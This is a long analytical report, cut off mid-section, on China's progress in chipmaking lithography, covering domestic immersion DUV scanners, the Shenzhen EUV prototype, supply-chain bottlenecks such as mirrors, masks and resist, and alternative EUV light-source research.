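On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai, which it did not name, had begun manufacturing immersion scanners. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, and to deliver the first ones to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT later in 2026. ASML's shares fell more than 8 percent at one point that day.

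Reuters identified the company the next day as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, citing one unnamed person (Potkin, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*). Corporate records show Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has two state-owned shareholders, Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust. Its registered capital is 7 billion yuan, or about $1 billion, roughly the price of eleven ASML immersion scanners. It has no website. Potkin's source said Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and the records show it shares an address with Yuliangsheng. The same source said the scanner needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

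ASML's finance chief told analysts in July that the company expects to ship about 130 immersion systems in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. Five Chinese machines would be less than 4 percent of that. ASML plans to raise its immersion capacity by 30 percent in 2027, so even 20 Chinese machines would equal about 12 percent of what it could make then. "Mass production" overstates production on this scale, although building several machines to one design is a real step beyond prototypes.

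Even the number five is uncertain. Three days after The Information's report, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) described the first five as already delivered. In September the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng would produce 12 by the end of the year. Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three test machines by late 2025, but adding those to Aishengna's five gives only eight. The Financial Times also described Yuliangsheng as building its own machine. TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* points out that this is hard to square with Aishengna having absorbed Yuliangsheng's team. The companies may be counting prototypes differently, or there may be two overlapping projects.

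### The parts China can't yet make well

Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that most components in Aishengna's scanner are Chinese but some critical ones come from Japan, and that late deliveries from Chinese suppliers have slowed production. Nobody has said publicly which parts are Japanese. The light source is a plausible guess, because the Japanese company Gigaphoton and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate that market.

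A working scanner also needs a coater track, the machine that applies, bakes and develops the resist, and a resist made for immersion. Chinese suppliers trail in all four of these areas:

| Part or material | Leading suppliers | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Projection lens | Zeiss, which sells only to ASML | Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, founded in 2022 |
| Light source | Cymer and Gigaphoton | Beijing RSLaser, with a prototype for 90 and 65 nm tools |
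| Coater track | Tokyo Electron, with about 90 percent of the market | Kingsemi, at 28 nm |
| Immersion resist | mostly Japanese companies | several, with under 1 percent of the market |

RSLaser may be further along than the table suggests, since SMEE's 28 nm system reportedly uses one of its lasers. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the Financial Times that building a light source is easy but keeping it stable at high power is hard.

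The lens may be the bigger problem. Two people told the Financial Times that Yuliangsheng's machines use Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and industry insiders suggested that the lenses could have come from China's secondhand market. Secondhand lenses may be enough for a few prototypes, but they aren't a way to expand production, since building a scanner with a lens from a working ASML machine in China doesn't increase the country's total.

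Huawei is trying to fix this. Its venture arm and a fund it backs have both invested in Fujian Zhiqi. The fund paid about $15 million for 37 percent of the company in 2023, which valued it at around $40 million. By comparison, Zeiss SMT's revenue was €4.1 billion in 2024. More money could help, but Zeiss has also had decades to learn how to polish and measure these lenses.

### How good the scanner is

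Aishengna hasn't published the scanner's throughput or overlay. The only specific comparison comes from the Financial Times, which likened Yuliangsheng's machine to the NXT:1950i, a scanner ASML introduced in 2008. The NXT:1950i is older than any immersion model ASML lists under the Dutch export controls, so its overlay is presumably worse than the controls' 2.40 nm limit. A Chinese scanner of the same quality would therefore fall just short of the Dutch threshold for restriction.

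ASML's fastest current immersion scanner can expose up to 330 wafers an hour, with an overlay of 2.5 nm between machines. Some of its other models, from the NXT:2000i onwards, are more accurate.

Aishengna hasn't disclosed its machines' throughput, which matters as much as the number it builds. If the 20 machines planned for 2027 each exposed 500 wafers a day, about a third of what ASML's busier EUV scanners averaged in 2022, together they would make about 300,000 exposures a month. If each 7 nm-class wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, that is enough for 7,500 wafers a month, more than a third of the lowest estimate of China's advanced output in early 2026. At 100 wafers a day, the machines could finish only 1,500 a month.

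The calculation also assumes that the scanner's overlay is good enough for 7 nm chips. If it isn't, the machines could still print 28 nm chips or the coarser layers of advanced chips, which would free some of SMIC's ASML scanners for more demanding work. This is probably how Chinese immersion scanners will first add to the supply of AI chips.

### What the trials have found

In September 2026 SMIC and Huawei were testing Yuliangsheng's machine on simpler chips while engineers continued to refine it, according to TrendForce's summary of the Financial Times report. SMIC had been testing the scanner for a year by then and had bought some of the machines, but it still relied on ASML's for production. None of the companies seems to have published a yield, an overlay measurement or even a wafer count since then.

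Qualifying a new scanner takes a long time even when it works, so a year of testing isn't a bad sign. In *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026), technology policy adviser Paul Triolo says the hard part is making the machines commercially viable and running them around the clock for a full year. A fab can't test that in much less than a year, so the first useful results from Aishengna's own machines are unlikely before the second half of 2027.

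UBS expects China to make immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). But AI Futures Project's median forecast for a commercially viable Chinese immersion scanner that can make 7 nm chips is 2035.

### Why fabs avoided Chinese scanners

A toolmaker needs a busy fab to find its machine's faults, because many appear only after thousands of wafers or when the machine has to align its patterns with layers printed on another company's scanner. But a fab that runs those wafers risks losing them, and fabs had little reason to take that risk as long as they could buy from ASML. SMEE's scanners therefore got little use and improved slowly, so fabs kept buying ASML's.

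US export controls, particularly the October 2022 rules, changed this. American Affairs argues that without them Chinese fabs would have remained reluctant to rely on inferior domestic tools. Nikkei Asia reports that SMIC and CXMT have since continued trials of various kinds of Chinese equipment despite significant yield losses. Chipmakers also give Chinese toolmakers the data and settings from their foreign machines so that the toolmakers can adjust their own machines.

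Huawei's involvement may matter just as much, because SMEE never had a customer with so much to gain from its success. Lin describes Huawei as a project manager that funds suppliers, tests the scanner on its own production lines and helps persuade other fabs to try it.

CXMT can't buy EUV machines, so it makes memory chips with immersion multi-patterning. Memory prices have risen steeply in 2026, so even a slow scanner could pay for itself. Memory is also the tighter limit on Huawei's AI chips, so CXMT is arguably the most important of the three customers.

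The pressure to switch to Chinese scanners is still weaker than it looks. CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. A fab with unused ASML scanners in storage can test a Chinese one slowly, and will probably use it where mistakes would do the least damage. A ban on servicing the ASML machines would increase the pressure to switch much faster than a ban on new sales.

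### What an EUV programme could reuse

Immersion and EUV scanners both move a mask and a wafer in opposite directions at high speed and must keep them aligned to within a few nanometres. Much of the control software, the alignment sensors and the methods for measuring errors could be reused in an EUV scanner. Some of the stage design could be too, although an EUV stage has to work in a vacuum, where it can't float on air or use it to carry away heat.

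SMEE has some relevant experience from its dry scanners. In November 2026 it showed a new platform and said it controls the whole supply chain for it, including the lenses, sensors and high-speed stages. Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* reports SMEE's claims that these machines have processed more than 10 million wafers in commercial fabs and operate more than 92 percent of the time. At 100 wafers an hour and that uptime, 10 million wafers is only about 12 machine-years of work, but that is still far more production experience than any Chinese immersion scanner has. The platform uses light of 248 or 365 nm, and SMEE says its overlay and throughput are still catching up with foreign machines.

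The optics and light source carry over to EUV much less, because EUV needs mirrors and a tin plasma. Skill in polishing and measuring lenses would help with mirrors, but Yuliangsheng doesn't gain that skill by installing secondhand Zeiss lenses.

The immersion scanner's most valuable contribution to the EUV effort may be experienced service engineers. They learn which parts wear out, how a machine drifts between repairs, and how to get it running again before a fab loses a day's production. They would learn more of this from twenty scanners at several fabs than from a prototype in a laboratory. However, the Shenzhen team finished its EUV prototype in early 2025, before SMIC's immersion trial became public, and has had to design its machine without most of these lessons.

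Experience with immersion scanners doesn't guarantee success with EUV. Nikon had decades of experience and made its own lenses, but it still gave up on EUV. Even in immersion, it sold only 11 scanners in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next.

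## The EUV prototype in Shenzhen and the parts it depends on

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed in December 2025 that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a Chinese EUV prototype early that year and was testing it. The machine generated EUV light but had apparently not yet produced working chips.

The Shenzhen prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. After failing to match ASML's size, the team made the prototype many times larger to get more power. Its size matters little in a laboratory, but it would be a problem in a fab, where cleanroom space is expensive.

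### Between light and a chip

A machine that has made no working chips could be at an early or late stage of development. To make them, its mirrors have to direct the light to the wafer and focus it well enough to print fine lines across the whole exposure field, and its stages have to align each layer with the one below. ASML took two years to go from printing its first fine lines to making full-size test chips.

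One of Reuters' sources credited a state laboratory, the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, with getting EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational. It is unclear whether the machine has printed a pattern since then, and there seem to be no later reports of an exposed wafer. In October 2026, ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, which summarises a Korea Herald article, still gave the machine's status as of December 2025.

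The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* gives 2028 as the target for starting mass production, but Reuters' sources spoke only of working chips. ASML took more than a decade to go from test chips to commercial ones.

The Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes working on it, which together have thousands of engineers. State media have identified Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier close to Xi Jinping, as the head of the wider semiconductor strategy. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay in the journal American Affairs, counts about thirty organisations in Huawei's network that work on advanced lithography. According to AI Futures Project, it is unclear how the Shenzhen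 project relates to SiCarrier and Yuliangsheng, the Huawei-linked companies behind the immersion scanner.

Huawei keeps its semiconductor teams apart, and one source said the teams don't know what the others are working on. This protects the project from leaks but probably slows it down. Changing one part of an EUV machine often causes problems in another, and engineers find those problems faster when they can talk to each other.

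### What the evidence is

Because the project is secret, Reuters relied mostly on people it didn't name:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The prototype generates EUV light but has made no working chips | two people with knowledge of the project |
| Former ASML engineers built it | the same two people |
| Huawei coordinates the work | the same two people and a third source |
| The Changchun institute's work made it operational | one person |
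| It contains export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon | one person and an additional source |
| Recruits work under false names | one person, with confirmation from another |
| China offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) | government policy documents |
| Chinese auctions still sell older ASML equipment | auction listings |

The documents show that China was recruiting and that a market in used machines exists, but the case for the prototype itself depends on two anonymous people. They seem credible because they did not talk like people trying to impress foreigners. They described the machine as crude, said its optics were well behind ASML's, and did not present the official target as realistic.

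*Innovation under Pressure* is more skeptical of the Reuters article, citing it as an example of unreliable coverage "replete with false names and secure entry systems". But it doesn't identify a technical error, and it says Chinese toolmakers are advancing faster than most people expected. Its complaint seems to be about how little outsiders can see, which is fair, since the Chinese industry association told its members in 2024 to be careful when talking to foreigners.

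Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed to foreign journalists in September 2026 that China was developing EUV equipment, but said it still depended on DUV for advanced chips. He gave no details of progress and no date for mass production, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为余承东：中国正研发极紫外光刻设备*.

### Two rumours

In March 2025, social media posts claimed that Huawei was testing an EUV machine at its site in Dongguan, near Shenzhen, and would begin trial production in the third quarter of 2025 and mass production in 2026. The posts may have been based on real work, since the Shenzhen prototype was already running. But the schedule was wrong, because a year after trial production was supposed to begin, Yu was still describing DUV as the only option.

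The other rumour came from the US government. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had told ASML's leaders in several meetings that one of the company's EUV machines might be in China. The report relied on people familiar with the talks, according to Gore-Langton's *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026). The Commerce Department has not said whether it has evidence, according to Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines*.

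An EUV machine would be hard to smuggle. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, reports that industry observers ridiculed the idea because a machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in large cargo planes and needs long installation and calibration. ASML added that it makes few of these machines and that its own staff have to maintain them constantly. ASML would presumably notice if one went missing, and the machine wouldn't run for long without ASML's engineers.

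ASML also said that it had never shipped China any part "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine", according to Reuters' *US tells ASML it's concerned one of its chipmaking tools may be in China*. The denial covers only what ASML itself shipped. Other owners could have sold EUV parts that later reached Shenzhen through intermediaries, and a source who heard about a machine containing ASML parts might well have called it an ASML machine. This explanation is a guess, but it would require far fewer people to keep a secret than a stolen scanner would.

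### Projection mirrors and their coatings

Reuters' two main sources said the prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because its builders can't get optics like those from Zeiss. The Changchun institute is China's most likely source of a replacement. In 2017 it completed a state project that printed 32 nm lines with a two-mirror EUV system. The institute reported that the mirrors' combined error was less than 0.75 nm.

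That is better than the limit of just under 1 nm that a rule of thumb gives for a sharp image. But a scanner has six projection mirrors, and if their errors are independent, six mirrors of the same quality would have a combined error of about 1.3 nm (0.75 × √3), which is over the limit. The mirrors would also have to keep the image sharp across a field 26 mm wide, which is much harder than printing a small patch. The institute may well have improved since 2017, but one of Reuters' sources said its optics still needed significant refinement.

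Zeiss already makes such mirrors, so they are physically possible. The obstacle is precision manufacturing, and much of that is measurement. Opticians measure the surface, remove a little material where it is too high, and measure again. They can't correct an error that their instruments don't detect, so polishing to a tenth of a nanometre requires an instrument at least that accurate, and Zeiss had to develop its own.

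The next challenge is making the mirrors in volume. Zeiss says its EUV mirrors take months to produce. If one production line finished a mirror every three months, building 20 scanners a year would take 50 lines, because each scanner needs ten mirrors besides the collector and the mask. A factory would also have to get most of its mirrors right, while the builders of a prototype can pick the best from many attempts.

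Multilayer coatings are probably the easier half of the problem. Researchers in several countries can make coatings that reflect nearly 70 percent of EUV light, at least on small samples. On a large curved mirror, light arrives at different angles in different places, so the thickness of the layers has to vary across the surface, and any error reduces the light reflected. Over eleven reflections, counting the mask, a drop in reflectivity from 70 to 68 percent cuts the light that gets through by 27 percent. Here too the obstacle is precision manufacturing, which gets harder as the mirror gets larger.

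Frank Rohmund, who leads Zeiss's semiconductor division, called 15 years a "reasonable assumption" for China to develop EUV machines, though he added that its progress was hard to quantify, according to Kyriasoglou and Engle, in *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*. He is well placed to judge how hard the mirrors are to make, but not necessarily what the Changchun institute can do. In March 2025 the institute was offering lithography researchers with doctorates "uncapped" salaries and grants of up to 4 million yuan ($560,000), so it has money but still needs people.

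### Wafer stages

ASML's scanners have two wafer stages. One holds a wafer under the projection optics while the machine measures and aligns the next wafer on the other. In The Korea Herald's *China's homegrown DUV jolts chip industry, but yield test looms*, Kim Hyung-jun, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, said China's new immersion scanner appears to have only one stage. SMEE says its dry scanners have domestic dual stages, Global Times reported in November 2026, but dry scanners print much coarser patterns, so their stages can be less accurate.

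Having one wafer stage instead of two would hardly slow an early Chinese EUV machine, so it wouldn't need the second stage until its light source improves. If measuring and aligning a wafer takes 15 seconds, ASML's NXE:3400C would need 36 seconds per wafer with one stage instead of its usual 21, and its output would fall from 170 wafers an hour to about 100. But a machine with a weak source and poor mirrors might spend almost three minutes on each wafer, so an extra 15 seconds would lower its output only from about 21 wafers an hour to 19.

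An EUV stage has to reach accurate positions quickly, in a vacuum, and usually while floating on magnets. Engineers understand the physics well, but China lacks precision manufacturing and experience. Stages are probably still among its better prospects, because it can learn from the many DUV scanners it owns.

### Masks, mask inspection and pellicles

An EUV mask begins as a blank, a very flat glass plate with a reflective coating like that of the mirrors and a light-absorbing film on top. A tiny bump in the glass lifts every layer above it, so light reflected there travels a path shorter by twice the bump's height. If the bump is 3.4 nm high, that light ends up half a wavelength out of step with the light around it. The two can cancel out, creating a dark spot that isn't in the design and that the scanner prints in every copy.

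Inspection tools that use longer wavelengths can miss such bumps, so the best ones use EUV light. The Japanese company Lasertec leads this market, and two other Japanese companies, AGC and Hoya, make most of the world's mask blanks. US export controls already cover the equipment for making and inspecting EUV masks.

No Chinese company is known to sell EUV blanks or an inspection tool that works with EUV light. But the Chinese startup EUVIC Optics says its prototype light source can already be used to find defects in chips and develop resists, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). These uses are more plausible than printing chips, because inspection needs far less light. China could therefore have its own EUV inspection tools years before it has a production scanner.

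A prototype doesn't need perfect mask blanks, because engineers can accept a few defects or shift the pattern so that its dark areas cover them. But commercial chips need dozens of masks, including several for EUV layers, and the supplier has to make nearly perfect blanks consistently. The main obstacle is precision manufacturing, though Chinese companies also have little reason to build a factory because they have no EUV customers yet.

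Pellicles, the membranes that keep particles off the mask, are hard to make because they must be thin enough to let most of the EUV light through but strong enough to survive the heat and hydrogen. EUVIC protects its mirrors with a film of carbon nanotubes, a material other companies are developing for pellicles. China therefore has at least some experience with the material, but that doesn't mean it can make a full-size pellicle that survives in a scanner.

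Chipmakers can work without pellicles if they inspect their masks often, but this is riskier for AI chips than for phone chips. The 858-square-millimetre exposure field holds six phone chips of 137 square millimetres, so one particle on the mask may ruin a sixth of the chips on every wafer until someone notices. Only two dies the size of those in Huawei's Ascend 950 fit in the field, so the same particle would ruin half of them. If one die filled the field, the particle would ruin every chip on the wafer.

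### Resist

Chinese companies have barely begun research on EUV resists, according to AI Futures Project. The obstacle is know-how, which chemists gain largely by exposing one formulation after another to EUV light. Foreign resist makers did this for years on ASML's machines. Chinese companies have had little EUV light to work with, so weak sources like EUVIC's could help here too.

A fab doesn't need much resist, so the Shenzhen team may be able to get enough from abroad for its tests, but that supply won't be enough for a production line. Resist usually goes bad within months, so China can't stockpile it for years as it did with scanners. A fab that used Japanese resist in an otherwise Chinese EUV machine would need new shipments every few months, and Japan would have to allow their export.

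### Measurement and control software

A scanner's sensors constantly locate alignment marks, map the height of the wafer's surface and track the stages, and software uses these measurements to correct the next exposure. SMEE's sensors for dry scanners give China a starting point. A fab also needs separate machines to check overlay and find defects, and export controls already restrict some of them. Without these machines, a Chinese team could build a good EUV scanner and still struggle to find out why its chips didn't work.

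An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code. AI Futures Project suggests that AI coding agents could already help write such software, and simulations might replace some physical experiments. Writing the software is the part that AI could speed up most, but much of the software's value depends on knowing what to correct, which still requires measurements from a working machine. For example, engineers learn how a mirror changes shape as it warms up by running thousands of wafers, and the prototype may not have exposed any wafers yet.

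Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that controlling particles and managing the hydrogen inside an EUV system take "decades of accumulated know-how".

### What recruits and stolen secrets can provide

The project has bought know-how more aggressively than anything else. Its team includes recently retired, Chinese-born engineers and scientists from ASML. Recruiters favoured them because they had sensitive knowledge and faced fewer professional constraints after leaving the company. One veteran was surprised to receive an identity card with a false name along with his signing bonus. Once inside, he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Reuters' two main sources said reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without these people.

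In a 2021 survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, seven industry experts rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. They considered this about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined, AI Futures Project reports. After leaving TSMC and Samsung, Liang Mong Song and the engineers he brought with him made SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, a serious competitor.

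ASML's engineers know most about the work ASML does itself, and it leaves the mirrors to Zeiss. ASML also says it limits access to EUV knowledge even among its own staff. The prototype's strengths and weaknesses fit this pattern. One of the best-known recruits is Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, and the machine produces light but is held back by its mirrors.

ASML has little control over former employees. It has confidentiality agreements, but European privacy laws limit how far it can track people who leave, and enforcing a contract in China is difficult. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer over stolen trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continues to operate in Beijing with Chinese government support. One prominent China watcher called the prototype a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities,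 according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). The Dutch government is working on rules that would require research institutions to screen staff for access to sensitive technology.

Hackers have also broken into ASML several times, and AI Futures Project expects that a determined effort by the Chinese state would succeed. Stolen files help more with some parts than others. A copy of a program works as well as the original, and a drawing of a droplet generator saves months of guessing. A drawing of a mirror is less useful because it only gives the ideal shape, which the Changchun institute could probably calculate anyway, and engineers would still have to polish the mirror to that shape.

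### Why salvaged parts don't scale

The Shenzhen team takes components from older ASML machines and buys ASML suppliers' parts on secondhand markets, sometimes through several intermediaries to hide its identity from the seller. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera above each desk films their work, and those who succeed get a bonus.

ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, so most of the ASML machines China can salvage must be DUV scanners. These can supply stages, sensors, electronics and wafer-handling robots, but their glass lenses are useless for EUV. Nikon and Canon have never sold EUV scanners, so their parts probably help with the same things. (Canon said it wasn't aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment.) Salvage therefore helps most with the parts China was already closest to making, and least with mirrors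 and light sources.

Real EUV parts are much scarcer, because chipmakers rarely retire a machine they are still paying for. A few used or surplus parts could be enough to study and to complete one prototype, but the team would have to find them all again for a second machine. An EUV machine has 100,000 or more components, so even if Chinese suppliers could make 99 percent of them, each copy would need at least 1,000 foreign ones.

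A production machine also uses up parts. In 2019, the collector mirrors in ASML's machines lasted a little over three weeks of continuous running, so one machine could need about 16 new or restored collectors a year, which no secondhand market can supply. If one machine has stages from an ASML scanner and the next has stages from a Nikon scanner, engineers have to tune each separately, and what they learn on one may not apply to the other.

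Dismantling immersion scanners for parts in Shenzhen also leaves fewer of them for chip production. The team can avoid this by buying older dry scanners, though their parts are less accurate.

Salvaged parts are still useful. With a salvaged stage, a team can start working on its light source and optics years before it has a stage of its own, and the graduates are learning how to make replacements. Jeff Koch of SemiAnalysis, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that the project was "technically feasible" and only a question of time. He would count it as meaningful progress if the light source were powerful enough, reliable and didn't produce too much contamination.

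### Has China been overestimated or underestimated?

Ahn told The Korea Herald in April 2026 that a one-off demonstration of a Chinese EUV system is possible, but that a system for high-volume manufacturing is unlikely within a decade. He pointed to the failure of Nikon and Canon.

He also suggests, in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), that Chinese announcements might be meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are futile. In the same article, Kim adds that state-funded researchers are under pressure to show results and that a publicised prototype attracts money. CSIS describes similar incentives for local governments, which compete for Beijing's attention by presenting small advances as large ones. It also notes that state funding often leaves behind "rotten tail" projects, which keep their political support after they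 stop making technical sense.

These are good reasons to distrust a press release about a new light source, but they apply much less to the Shenzhen machine, which the government kept secret. It gave the engineers false names and didn't respond when Reuters asked about the machine. A deliberate leak is conceivable, but the sources would then probably have described the machine more favourably. The sceptics' stronger arguments are their doubts about mirrors, masks and resist, which don't depend on anyone's motives.

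*Innovation under Pressure* argues that the American strategy of blocking a few essential technologies has already failed. According to the essay, half the equipment in every new Chinese fab could be made in China by 2028. It also describes a new state venture fund that may eventually raise up to 1 trillion yuan ($144 billion) and wait 15 to 20 years for results, about as long as EUV took ASML. South Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, called China's progress with immersion scanners "shocking and faster than expected".

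Progress with other tools is weak evidence about EUV. Etching and deposition machines had several makers around the world, and a Chinese company could start with easy steps and sell its early machines to fabs that were already running. EUV has no such easy steps. But the optimists are right that Huawei can bring suppliers and customers together. Lin Qingyuan of Bernstein, speaking about Huawei's role in DUV, said that a prototype achieves nothing by itself and that thousands of suppliers and customers have to move together (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*).

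The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Even *Innovation under Pressure* says that the day when Chinese chipmakers are fully free of American technology is "still quite distant". The prototype shows that China can assemble an EUV machine with foreign parts and former ASML staff, which many people doubted in 2024. It shows almost nothing about whether the Changchun institute can make a hundred good mirrors a year, which matters more for how long the controls will last.

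## Other routes to EUV light in China, Russia, Japan and the United States

ASML makes EUV light with a carbon dioxide laser and tin droplets. Chinese groups are working on sources that use different lasers, electric discharges or a particle accelerator, and in October 2026 a Shanghai start-up exhibited a prototype light source. Teams in Russia, Japan and the United States have their own alternatives, including two that don't use EUV. Most of these projects would supply only the light and would still need someone else's scanner.

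### Solid-state lasers

Lin Nan, the former ASML scientist, leads a team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics. *Experimental Study on EUV Radiation Characteristics of 1 μm Laser‐Excited Solid Sn* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports the team's best-known result. The researchers fired a 1.064-micrometre laser at solid tin in a vacuum chamber. Each pulse lasted 5.8 billionths of a second and carried up to 600 millijoules. A movable mount turned the tin so that every pulse hit fresh metal, and a calibrated meter 26 degrees to the side of the beam measured the usable light around 13.5 nm.

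The team then varied how intensely the laser hit the tin. Too weak a pulse strips too few electrons from the tin, which then emits too much light at longer wavelengths, while too strong a pulse shifts the light towards shorter ones. Conversion efficiency peaked at 3.42 percent, at an intensity of 82 billion watts per square centimetre. At an eighth of that intensity, efficiency was about a fifth as high.

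Even at the peak, only 7 percent of the plasma's light between 7 and 20 nm fell in the usable band. Conversion efficiency counts only the light emitted on the laser's side, so it could not exceed half of that share, or 3.5 percent. The experiment had almost reached this limit, and further gains have to come from a purer spectrum. Dutch researchers have reached a purity of about 13 percent with a similar laser, which would raise the limit to near 6 percent, roughly what ASML gets from carbon dioxide lasers.

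The result is good but not a record. Hu and colleagues list 4.9 percent from a Florida team in 2007. Their own target was a solid piece of metal, although Asia Times describes it as molten droplets, which would be closer to a working source. A scanner's source needs at least 50,000 fresh targets a second for weeks. Hu and colleagues suggest more modest uses, writing that a 1-kilowatt laser at 3 percent efficiency would produce watts of EUV, enough for exposure tests and mask inspection.

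These lasers are attractive mainly because they waste less electricity. According to Hu and colleagues, solid-state lasers turn about 20 percent of their electricity into laser light, while carbon dioxide lasers turn less than 5 percent. After accounting for conversion efficiency at the plasma, 0.7 percent of a solid-state laser's electricity becomes usable EUV, compared with at most 0.3 percent for a carbon dioxide laser at 6 percent conversion efficiency. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times adds that China already has a large solid-state laser industry and that this route avoids patents on carbon dioxide systems.

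*Characteristics of extreme ultraviolet emissions* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up experiment in which a green pulse hit the tin 10 or 20 billionths of a second before the main pulse. Spectral purity rose by 69 percent, to 12.2 percent. But conversion efficiency rose by only 4 percent at 26 degrees from the beam and 18 percent at 39 degrees, so most of the gain in purity did not become extra EUV power. Because the output varies with direction, an efficiency measured from a single angle is somewhat uncertain.

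Researchers at Utsunomiya University in Japan and their partners have had more success by splitting the laser beam. In *Efficient extreme ultraviolet emission by multiple laser pulses*, Sugiura, Yazawa and colleagues (2024) reported a conversion efficiency of 1.7 percent from a single 1-micrometre beam on solid tin. Two beams, each 30 degrees off the perpendicular, raised this to 3.8 percent, and a 60-degree angle raised it to 4.7 percent.

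In *40% boost in extreme ultraviolet conversion efficiency via simultaneous dual-beam 2-µm laser irradiation*, Nagahama, Nishimiya and colleagues (2026) tested two simultaneous laser beams at a wavelength of 2 micrometres, which makes a less dense plasma that reabsorbs less of its own light. One beam of 40 millijoules converted 2.6 percent of its energy into EUV light. Two beams of 20 millijoules, focused more tightly to keep the intensity the same, converted 3.6 percent. The team thinks the wider heated region cools more slowly and so emits for longer.

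This route lacks a strong enough laser. The best 2-micrometre laser that Nagahama and colleagues cite delivers 270 W. ASML's 250 W source makes about 1,290 W of usable EUV at the plasma. Producing that much at 3.6 percent efficiency would take a 36-kilowatt laser, more than 130 times as powerful as the one they cite. Japanese public agencies and the Sumitomo Foundation are funding the research. If it succeeds, the most obvious customer is ASML, whose High-NA machines use up to 33,600 kilowatt-hours a day.

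### Electric discharges

Zhao Yongpeng's group at the Harbin Institute of Technology makes EUV light mostly with electricity. The group now uses a laser to vaporise a little tin between two electrodes, then a high-voltage pulse to drive a current through the vapour. The current's magnetic field squeezes the plasma into a thin column, which gets hot enough to emit EUV. This method needs a much smaller laser than ASML's, but the electrodes overheat and wear away, and the debris can coat the mirrors.

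The Harbin light source won first prize in a provincial competition at the end of 2024, according to a South China Morning Post article reposted on a web forum. Asia Times, citing unnamed Chinese media, puts the light source's output at around 100 W but doesn't say where it was measured.

The group's own published figures are far lower. *13.5nm放电Xe等离子体极紫外光源* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier prototype that used xenon gas instead of tin and fired 1,000 times a second. It emitted 1.4 W over a half-sphere, which varied by 26 percent either way, and the group estimated that about 100 milliwatts reached the intermediate focus. The reported 100 W is a thousand times as much. A large increase is possible, because tin converts energy better than xenon and the group has had years to improve its source. But someone may also have misreported 100 milliwatts as 100 watts.

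Even if the source does produce 100 W, how many wafers it could print depends on where that power is measured. Zhao and colleagues cite an older commercial xenon source that emitted 35 W over a half-sphere but delivered only 3.5 W to the intermediate focus, assuming that its mirrors collected 10 percent of the light. By that ratio, 100 W at the plasma would be 10 W at the intermediate focus. At a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre, a scanner otherwise like ASML's NXE:3400C would print about 13 wafers an hour with 10 W at the intermediate focus and about 96 with 100 W there.

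There is good reason to doubt that discharges can power a production scanner. Wang, Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *激光诱导放电等离子体极紫外光源的研究*, simulated a source of this type and got an efficiency of 0.23 percent. At that rate, making 100 W of EUV would take 43 kilowatts of input to the discharge, much of which would end up as heat in or near the electrodes. ASML's NXE:3100 machines mainly used laser-assisted discharge sources, which at first delivered 4 or 5 W, according to Zhao and colleagues. ASML then moved to laser-produced plasma.

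Huawei was rumoured to be testing an EUV machine in Dongguan that used a discharge source, according to TrendForce's *Decoding China's Lithography Push to Challenge ASML* (2025). The machine did not appear on schedule, but this is only weak evidence against discharge sources, since the rumour may have been wrong. These sources are more likely to be used for mask inspection, which is what the Harbin group designed its 2018 prototype for.

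### Langdao's prototype in wafers per hour

In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV source at an industry fair in Shanghai. Researchers from Tsinghua University's gas discharge laboratory founded the company in 2024. Its investors include Woyan Capital and SMIC Capital, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), which doesn't give the amounts they invested.

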